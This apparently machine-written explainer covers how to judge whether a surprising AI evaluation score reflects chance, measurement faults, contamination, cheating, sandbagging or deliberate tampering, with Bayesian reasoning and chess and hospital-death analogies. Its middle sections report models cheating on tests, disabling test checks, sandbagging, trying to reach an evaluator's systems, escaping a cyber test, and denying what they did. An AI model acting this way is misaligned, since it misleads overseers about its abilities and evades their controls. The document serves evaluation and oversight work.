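# Inferring deliberate tampering from surprising outcomes in AI evaluation and incident review

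## What can lie behind a surprising AI result

Companies and government institutes test AI models to learn what the models can do and whether they are safe to release. Sometimes a result is surprising, meaning that it was improbable given what the evaluators believed beforehand. It may be a score far above or below expectation, or strange behaviour from a model already in use. Somebody then has to decide whether the cause was chance, a bug, leaked answers, a model that cheated, or a person or model that interfered on purpose. Courts, sports federations and election officials have made such decisions for much longer, and statisticians have studied how these decisions go wrong.

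In an invented example, a developer tests every version of its model on 200 tasks in which the model must break into a practice computer system. Under the developer's own rules, a model that solves at least half the tasks needs extra safeguards before release. Version 1 solves 124 tasks, or 62%. Version 2 solves only 82, or 41%, although it beat version 1 on every other test the developer ran. By this measure, version 2 is less dangerous and can be released with fewer safeguards. A reviewer suspects that somebody, or the model itself, deliberately caused the 21-point drop.

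### How an AI evaluation works

An evaluation is a test for an AI system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as a set of tasks, each with fixed inputs and a criterion of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators often run several because a model's output varies. Software called a harness gives the model its tasks and records what happens. Other software, called a scaffold, lets the model act by carrying out the commands it writes and returning the results. A grader, often a short program but sometimes another model or a human, then decides whether the trial succeeded. The transcript is the record of the model's messages, written reasoning and tool use in one trial.

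In the invented case, version 2 receives a description of the target system and a command line. The system contains a "flag", a string of letters and numbers that only a successful intruder should be able to read. The grader checks whether the model has submitted it. The real cyber tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), work this way.

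The 41% therefore depends on the model, scaffold, harness, tasks and grader together, though published scores are mostly listed under the model's name alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for models to fix, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. If the invented developer updated its scaffold between versions, that change could explain much of the 21-point fall, even if nothing was broken and nobody did anything wrong.

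### The rival explanations

Version 2 may be worse at breaking into computers. Training that improves some skills can weaken others, and a developer that filtered hacking material out of the training data should expect this skill to decline. Reviewers who already suspect tampering tend to give this possibility little attention.

Ordinary variance is the difference between results that arises from chance, when nothing is broken and nobody has interfered. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. A 200-task test is noisier than that 500-task benchmark, but 21 points is still a lot to attribute to chance.

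A measurement fault is an unintended defect in the test, its software or its scoring that changes the result. The closest real parallel to the invented case comes from *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), which audited τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's software can re-grade old transcripts with newer grading code. It decided how to rebuild the test environment by checking for one particular agent name. Four files carried the name of a closely related agent, so the software rebuilt the environment without tools that the recorded actions needed. The replayed actions failed, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software still printed a score for each file, as if the replay had worked. A companion file with the expected name kept its old score, which shows that the name check caused the drop.

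*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a cruder fault, in which servers silently drop the end of a prompt that exceeds the model's limit, so the model fails a question it never received. Graders can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, whose grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After staff fixed this and other bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

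Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test questions or answers before or during the test, by accident or design. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates it with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key. The paper distinguishes data that reaches the model through training from answers the model obtains itself during the run.

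A score can fall because leaked answers had inflated the earlier one. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the stored history of code changes and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer's drop is almost exactly the size of the invented one, though some of it may reflect the loss of legitimate web searches. If someone closed a similar leak between versions 1 and 2, the 62% was the misleading figure.

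Evaluation cheating means solving a task by using a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how it is built, whatever the motive. This definition follows Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In the center's past transcripts, they found models that looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online, and models that crashed a target server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. Others switched off the checks in a coding test. Looking up the answer during a test counts as both cheating and contamination, so the labels overlap. To separate such lookups from manipulation of the grader, Angulo and colleagues ask whether the act changed the information the model had about the answer or how the grader handled the answer.

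Cheating by one model can also explain another model's low score. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. Version 2 of a model might score lower than version 1 because it cheats less.

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance by a model on a test of its abilities. It is the explanation that most worries safety researchers in a case like this one because, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes, a model with dangerous abilities could be released with fewer safeguards than it needs. The early demonstrations were fairly artificial. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that researchers in the study that coined the term told the model outright to answer wrongly where a correct answer might give away dangerous information. In another experiment, researchers told a model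 that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Its performance dropped, and its written reasoning stated the need to underperform. Both experiments show that a model can sandbag when given a reason, but they fall well short of showing that version 2 found a reason of its own.

Tampering is deliberate interference with a test, a system or its data, by a person or by a model. Insiders have the easiest access. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with a project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). An outsider would need a way in, such as a stolen password or a public dataset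 that supplies the test's tasks.

Sandbagging and tampering can coincide. A model that sandbags withholds its ability but leaves the test intact. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that bad actors could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, in which case the underperformance in the transcript results from someone tampering with the model.

### Interference and intent

Something can interfere with a result without anyone intending it. For example, benchmark questions can enter a model's training data because an automated crawler copied the web page they were on, without anyone deciding to include them. Anthropic describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier trials. The history was left there by mistake, and the fact that Claude read it does not alone establish that Claude understood it to be off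 limits.

Models also break rules without seeming to realize it. UK AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. When its staff asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their answers are weak evidence of misunderstanding, since the same models did not reliably admit what they had done.

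Low scores can mislead in the same way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's motives, describes a test of DeepSeek R1 whose documentation mentioned what would happen to the model's deployment if it scored too well. The model often mistook this for an instruction to underperform. From the score alone, nobody could tell whether it was trying to obey or scheming to hide its ability. Flawed training can also produce misleadingly low scores. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a botched attempt to remove a dangerous skill might only hide it.

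Conversely, an attempt at interference need not change any score. UK AISI once ran a cyber task that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and a reviewer who looked only at scores would have seen an ordinary failure.

How much intent matters depends on the decision at hand. NIST holds that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's, so a score inflated by a loophole is wrong whatever the model understood. The model's intent does matter for decisions about the model itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was doing so. Suppose a model deletes the code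 that monitors it. If it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter. Intent also matters when an employee's change to a script lowers a score, because the script needs the same repair whether the change was deliberate or a mistake, but the employee would be accused of different things.

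### From surprise to tampering in five premises

The reviewer who suspects foul play in the invented case is relying on an argument, though probably not a written one. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The result is improbable if nobody interfered.
2. The result is more probable if somebody tampered.
3. Tampering is not too rare in cases of this kind.
4. Investigators have excluded the other abnormal causes.
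5. The interference was deliberate.

People who infer tampering from a surprising result usually argue that the result is improbable and assume the rest, but even the improbability is harder to establish than it looks. A simple calculation that treats the tasks as independent suggests that two equally able models would show a fall this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. This calculation covers only chance, and the fall could also come from a new scaffold, a truncated prompt or a real loss of skill, none of which involves tampering.

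The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Whether tampering makes the result more probable depends on what the supposed culprit wanted. Someone who wanted version 2 released with light safeguards needed a score under 50% and had reason to avoid attention, so 48% would have suited them better than 41%. Version 2's strong results elsewhere count against a general loss of ability, but they fit a bug in this one test just as well as sabotage.

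Rarity can sink a case that looks overwhelming. The base rate is how often something occurs in the relevant class of cases before anyone considers the evidence at hand. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, put proven murders by medical staff at perhaps a dozen or so cases a year among many millions of workers. A cluster of deaths could be a million times more probable under murder than under chance, they write, and coincidence might still be the better explanation. (Bayes' rule is the formula that combines the two quantities.)

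For AI tests, the base rate depends heavily on what one counts. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and regard these figures as lower bounds. The figures describe models that took shortcuts to a higher score, so a reviewer cannot treat them as the rate at which insiders doctor results or models hide what they can do.

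Ruling out other causes takes the most work. Liu found four errors across two carefully maintained leaderboards. Each produced a believable number, and Liu discovered each one only by recomputing the results from lower-level records. A team's report that it looked and found no bug is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has independently re-graded the transcripts. Faults are also common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

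Showing that tampering was deliberate requires separate evidence, because intent can't be inferred from a score alone. That evidence may come from the transcript or from a person's access and motive. But transcripts can be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a cyber test and the transcripts were altered.

In most murder inquiries, the police have what the statistician Richard Gill, quoted by Leiden University (2023), calls "a body which has clearly been murdered", and they must find out who did it. Green and colleagues, Gill among them, explain that suspected killings in hospitals carry a further uncertainty, because the deaths may not be homicides at all. Similarly, the reviewer with the falling score has an odd number but hasn't established that anyone did anything wrong.

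Investigators who miss this can search for a culprit when there is none. After a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward in Toronto, suspicion fell on a nurse. It later emerged that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. A rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward raised similar suspicions, until a medical statistician worked out when the rise began and a neonatologist recognised that as the date the milk formula supplier had changed.

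## How much AI test results vary when nobody interferes

The argument for tampering begins with the premise that the result would be improbable if nobody had interfered. To judge that, a reviewer has to know how much scores vary without interference. A short formula gives part of this variation, but the rest has to be measured, which few developers did before 2025.

### The standard error of a score

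Suppose a model solves each task with probability p. Each task then adds a 1 or a 0 to the tally, with variance p(1−p). The score is the average over n tasks. If the tasks are independent, the variance of that average is p(1−p)/n, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

If a model scores 70% on 500 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 66% to 74%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

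When two scores are compared, their variances add. In the invented case, the scores of 62% and 41% on 200 tasks each have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 4.9 points. The 21-point fall is therefore 4.3 standard errors, and a simple calculation puts the probability of a fall that large happening by chance at less than 1 in 10,000.

A model's "true" score depends on what the reviewer wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider pool has a wider interval, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider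 pool. A reviewer asking whether something happened to this test needs accuracy on the fixed questions, while one asking whether version 2 is worse at hacking needs accuracy on the wider pool.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. But ten tasks may involve the same computer network, and a model that can't get into it fails all ten. With m tasks in each such cluster and a correlation ρ between them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the invented test consists of 20 networks with ten tasks each, and ρ is 0.3, this factor is 3.7 and the standard error of the difference rises from 4.9 to 9.4 points. The chance of a gap this large in either direction then rises from less than one in 10,000 to about one in 40. Corrections of this size occur in practice. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, clustered standard errors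 can be three or more times the naive ones, which ignore clustering.

Comparing two models question by question can measure the difference between them more precisely than comparing their totals. If the same questions are hard for both models, their scores rise and fall together, and the variance of the difference shrinks by twice their covariance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For two models that score near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Neither method can be used if the developer kept only the two totals.

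### Repeated runs of the same agent

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a test on the same questions reveals only prediction noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable word and should in theory produce the same output every time.

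They traced the variation to small early differences. In two runs on the same bug, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or word fragments). It then planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

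Chance differences between runs mostly cancel out over 500 tasks, but they can determine the result on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that one agent's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across runs, even though the software started in the same state each time. One bizarre transcript is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

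If the 200 hacking tasks behave like these coding tasks, the standard deviation would be at most about 2.8 points for a single run and about 4 for the difference between two runs. Run-to-run randomness alone doesn't explain a fall of 21 points, and confirming this takes few runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one or two runs per version are enough to detect a 10-point change, while a 2-point change takes about nine runs at typical noise and a 1-point change takes 36.

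### Looking at many tests

Developers rarely run only one benchmark. If a developer checks an unchanged model on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance that every score lands inside its 95% interval is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The chance that at least one lands outside is therefore 64%. (A streak picked out of a long record raises the same difficulty.)

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures whether a model's tendencies have shifted, such as its tendency to turn down power or resources it doesn't need. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. In two of the 40 cases, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, as a 5% error rate predicts. Anyone shown only those two cases would have seen a statistically significant difference, even though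 neither model had changed.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 benchmarks, the threshold becomes 0.25% each, so a result must differ by about three standard errors to count. The invented fall meets this at 4.3 standard errors, but not after accounting for the clusters, which reduces it to 2.2. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and also concluded that claims about which model beats which need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

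Benchmark scores are seldom independent. One bug in a shared scaffold can lower ten scores at once, so a drop across many tests is more likely than it would seem from multiplying the probabilities of the separate drops.

### Changes that repeated runs do not reveal

Ten runs on the same machines share any error those machines consistently introduce, so the scores may vary very little even though all ten are off by the same amount.

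Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured one such effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Staff had noticed that their scores did not match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system killed a task as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, whereas the leaderboard's provider tolerated short spikes.

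They then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource limits. Tripling the strict limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the killed attempts were failing anyway. Above that point, the success rate rose faster than the errors fell, because the model could now install large software packages and run heavy tests, which made the benchmark itself easier. With no limit, the success rate was 6 points higher than under the strict one. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts each, providing five times the normal memory changed the success rate by only 1.54 points.

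Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Its staff also noticed that success rates shift with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure this.

A test can change even if its owner leaves it alone. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine had broken because software they depended on had changed since the benchmark was built, and eight gave at least one valid solution too few resources to finish reliably. After the corrections, the score of Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the model Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. Someone who compared an old score with a new one without noticing the version number could have mistaken this for a large improvement in the agent's ability.

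Missing tasks have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. For a model that solves 70% of those 477, counting the missing 23 as failures would lower the score by 3.2 points.

The hardware can also change a model's answers directly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them affects the last digits. That order depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

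*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. The variation almost disappeared in a more precise 32-bit format. Customers who use a model over the internet can't control the hardware, batch size or number format. According to Thinking Machines Lab research quoted in a post by the software developer Willison, identical requests get different answers mainly because the load on the servers, and hence the batch size, changes.

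The effect of prompt wording is harder to generalise about. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. But in its own experiment on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

Where another model does the grading, the choice of that judge can matter more. Messing had three AI judges rate the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. A simplified version of the formula explains why the usual remedy fails:

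variance of the score = (question variance)/N + (prompt variance)/V + (judge variance)/M

Here N, V and M are the numbers of questions, prompt wordings and judges. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. A developer who uses thousands of questions but only one judge gets a narrow interval around a score that might have been different with another judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

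The judge's instructions can also affect scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the prompt format moved scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6 points. A second pairing did not show the same pattern, so a lab can't use a noise figure from somebody else's test. The invented hacking test doesn't depend on a judge's instructions, because a program checks the flag.

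### Systematic and incoherent errors

If chance and the set-up don't explain a low score, a reviewer might look for signs of purpose in the pattern of failures, assuming that deliberate failures would be consistent and accidental ones scattered. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent or scattered models' errors are.

They usually ask the same model each question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average.

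error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

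That conclusion drew objections. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* says the paper shifts from a technical meaning of "incoherence" to the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. One difficulty is that questions that need longer reasoning also tend to be harder. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The objection about the meaning of "incoherence" is harder to answer, because a model can make varied errors while pursuing one goal by different means.

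On a pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. If a model passes a share s of its attempts, its average squared error is 1 − s, made up of a squared bias of (1 − s)² and a variance of s(1 − s). The variance is therefore a share s of the error. Version 2 could reach 41% overall by solving the same 82 tasks every time and never the others, which gives an error-incoherence of 0, or by solving every task in 41% of attempts, which gives 0.41.

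The first pattern would fit a model that always holds back on certain tasks, but it would equally fit a missing skill or a grader that rejects correct answers to those tasks. The second, scattered pattern doesn't rule out intent, since a model could hold back in some runs and not in others. It does show that the model can sometimes solve the tasks and that they aren't simply broken, which is useful to know before discussing motive.

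Hägele and colleagues also limit their claim. They used tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

### What to record before a surprise

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out clustered and paired standard errors for language models and urged developers to report them. By July 2026, software could compute them from the output of common test harnesses, but *evalci* still describes most of the literature as reporting scores without error bars. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

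Kaplan's study is a good example of what a lab can do in advance. The main step is the null test, in which the lab runs an unchanged model repeatedly and records how much the score moves. The runs should cover different days and servers, since scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The lab can also use the null test to calculate the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest shift the test would detect 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. On the simple calculation, that is almost 14 points for the invented hacking test. A smaller fall would often have gone unnoticed, so a report of "no change" would have been weak evidence that the score had not fallen.

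The lab also needs the result of every task in every run, and a record of the exact set-up: the scaffold, prompts, grader, memory and time limits, hardware, number format, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Turning reasoning on or off can change the results. Kaplan trained one version of a Qwen model on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful, and another on correct advice. The first version gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest less often than the second, by 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off.

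Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether an update affects old results. A change in the first number means that old results must be rerun, a change in the second means that they only need regrading, and a change in the third means that they remain valid. Terminal-Bench has also raised the time limit for every task to eight hours so that frontier models rarely reach it.

Even a careful record will miss something. In *How to benchmark*, a guide to measuring software speed, Scherer (2026) mentions a 2009 study in which a different Unix username changed performance results by 10%. Scherer advises against comparing measurements from different sessions. To follow this advice, the invented developer would keep version 1 working and run it again alongside version 2. If version 1 still scores about 62%, the difference in scores comes from the model or from how the set-up handles it. If version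 1 now scores 45%, the set-up has changed, and the next step is to find out what changed and who or what changed it.

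## From an improbable result to the probability of cheating

The reviewer now knows roughly how rarely chance alone would produce the 21-point fall. But the decision depends on the probability that somebody tampered given that the score fell, and Bayes' rule relates this probability to the first.

### Bayes' rule and the falling score

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

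odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose somebody tampers with one run in 1,000, and a drop this large occurs in 80% of tampered runs and 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, though the 1% is close to the chance of such a drop once the calculation allows for clustered tasks. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/999 by 80 gives odds of about 0.08, or a probability of tampering of about 7%.

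Counting runs gives the same answer. In 100,000 runs, somebody tampers with 100, and 80 of those show the drop. Of the 99,900 runs that nobody tampers with, 999 show it too. Tampering therefore accounts for 80 of the 1,079 drops. Seeing a drop makes tampering 74 times as probable as it was before, but more than nine in ten drops still occur without tampering.

So far the calculation has treated all honest runs alike. Now suppose that 2% of runs have a measurement fault and that half of those faults produce such a drop, while honest runs without a fault still produce a drop like this 1% of the time.

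| Cause | Runs per 100,000 | Chance of such a drop | Drops | Share of all drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 100 | 80% | 80 | 3.9% |
| Measurement fault | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 48.6% |
| Neither | 97,900 | 1% | 979 | 47.5% |

The probability of tampering falls to about 4%, and a bug is now 12 times as probable as a culprit.

A better estimate of how often chance produces a drop like this would barely change the result. Suppose the tasks were independent after all, so that only one sound run in 10,000 shows such a drop. A reviewer who considers only tampering and chance would then put the probability of tampering at 89%. Including the table's 1,000 drops caused by faults lowers it to 7%, so ruling out chance mostly makes a fault more probable.

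The 80% may also be too high, since a careful culprit would have aimed for a score slightly under 50%. If only 10% of tampered runs fell as far as 21 points, the probability of tampering would drop to 0.5%. A real loss of skill should also have its own row, which could outweigh all the others.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. In the table, about 2% of untampered runs show the drop. A reviewer who commits the fallacy would conclude that a run showing the drop has about a 2% chance of being untampered, when the correct figure is 96%.

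*Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) illustrates the mistake with basketball. Nearly all NBA players practise hard, but hardly anyone who practises hard plays in the NBA. The paper also cites Sally Clark, a British solicitor who was wrongly convicted of murdering two of her children. The prosecution had put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million.

Even with a correct figure for how rarely two children in one family die naturally, the court also needed to know how rarely a mother murders two children, because one of these two rare things had happened. The fallacy was to leave out the second figure. Maharaj and colleagues locate it instead in the assumption that the two deaths were independent. That was a separate mistake, which only made the figure for natural deaths too small, since a shared cause could make a second death more probable after a first.

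### Where a base rate could come from

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to find because successful tampering stays hidden. Online chess has far more data but the same difficulty with players who secretly consult a chess program.

Proven cases are a starting point for estimating how common cheating is. Titled Tuesday is Chess.com's series of fast online tournaments for players with official titles such as grandmaster. According to the *Chess.com Fair Play Report* (2024), the company closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants over one year for cheating in these events. That figure excludes cheaters the company missed.

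To estimate the true cheating rate, the company built a statistical model of game results and simulated hundreds of thousands of past games. In every tournament, some players beat expectations by luck. The company counts how many more players beat expectations than the simulation predicts, and divides this surplus by the number of participants. If the model predicts that 25 players in a field of 500 will beat expectations and 30 do, the surplus is five and the estimated cheating rate is 1%. The method can't identify which five of the 30 cheated. The actual estimates are almost always below 2%.

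An AI lab with a long record of scores could count surplus drops in the same way, though its surplus would include undetected bugs. The model of honest play also has to be based on data free of cheating. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, Kenneth Regan explains that his analysis and the earlier Chess.com report it reproduced both used ratings from the international chess federation, FIDE, because players might have inflated their Chess.com ratings by cheating.

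Surveys can include cheaters who have never been caught, as long as they can safely answer honestly. Schu and Haller (2025), in *Cheating and Doping in Chess*, surveyed 1,924 German club players. Each player thought of a relative's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of the month, the player answered a harmless question about whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the player answered a question about cheating. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no", so they could not tell which question a player had answered, but they knew that about 67% would get the cheating question. If 20.5% of all players say yes, the birthday question should account for 16.3 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 4.2 points by 0.67 gives a cheating rate of about 6.2%.

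That estimate is for online cheating over 12 months, with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 9.3%. The players were volunteers, many recruited through social media and tournament posters, so the rate among all club players could differ. A lab could ask its staff similar questions. Surveying models is harder because their answers don't reliably disclose misconduct.

There may be no known cases of a new kind of tampering from which to estimate its base rate. If investigators check n runs thoroughly and find no tampering, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs put the limit at about 1%. This assumes that the checks would have caught any tampering and that future runs will resemble past ones, though those of a more capable model may not. However many clean runs they have, investigators should not set the base rate at zero, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could then raise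 it. Maharaj and colleagues make this point, known as Cromwell's rule, about a grandmaster who put the chance that a fellow player had cheated at 0%.

A reviewer with no usable base rate can calculate how common tampering would have to be for the evidence to make it more likely than not. On the table's figures, tampering would have to affect about one run in 41. People who disagree about the true rate may still agree that it is lower than that.

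### The dispute over Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023, Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US chess champion, played 46 games on Chess.com with three minutes per player, winning 45 and drawing the other. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, published a table in which results like these implied a rating of 3627, compared with Nakamura's actual rating of about 3300. Kramnik did not accuse Nakamura outright, but he wrote in a blog post that some of Nakamura's performances had probabilities "way below one percent" (quoted in Svensen, 2024, *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*).

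Maharaj and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the streak. Nakamura's opponents had an average rating of 2933, about 366 points below Nakamura's. The Elo formula, a standard way of turning rating gaps into expected results, converts this into odds of 10^(366/400), or about 8.2 to 1. That corresponds to a probability of 0.8916, which they took as the chance of winning each game. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

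46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

For the base rate, they used a remark by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand that online cheating must be "1 in 10,000". That makes the odds of innocence 10,000 to 1 before taking the streak into account. They assumed that a cheater would certainly have produced the streak, so the evidence multiplies those odds by 0.0286/1. The resulting odds are 286 to 1, a 99.65% probability that Nakamura was innocent. With a base rate of 1 in 500, the probability is 93.5%.

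The assumption that a cheat would always score 45.5 out of 46 is as unfavourable to Nakamura as possible. Someone who consulted a program only occasionally, or who lost a few games to avoid attention, would often fall short of that score. If such a cheat achieved it in only one of every 20 stretches of 46 games, the likelihood ratio in favour of cheating would fall from 35 to less than 2.

The streak probability errs the other way. It uses the Elo formula's expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, as the chance of a win, and so overstates the chance of winning. The calculation would also count 45 wins and a loss as the streak. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, modelled wins and draws separately and put the same streak at 1 in 521, about 15 times less probable. With that figure and a base rate of 1 in 500, Maharaj and colleagues'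 formula would give roughly even odds of cheating. The reassuring 93.5% therefore depended on a streak probability that was too high. The even odds are still not an estimate of whether Nakamura cheated, because the formula would assume a cheat who never fails and ignore how Kramnik came to pick these 46 games.

Maharaj and colleagues also suggest that a frustrated opponent who loses one game tends to lose the next, and that this correlation between games favours innocence. Rosenthal tested for it in Nakamura's results and found almost no correlation between successive games after allowing for the players' ratings.

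Maharaj and colleagues take their base rate from Anand's figure, which they read as one cheat per 10,000 players, but Anand seems to have been making a loose guess about games. The headline they reproduce continues, "But there are millions of games". In an interview reported by The Hindu in 2022, Anand said of online cheating, "I don't know the percentage", and again mentioned millions of games.

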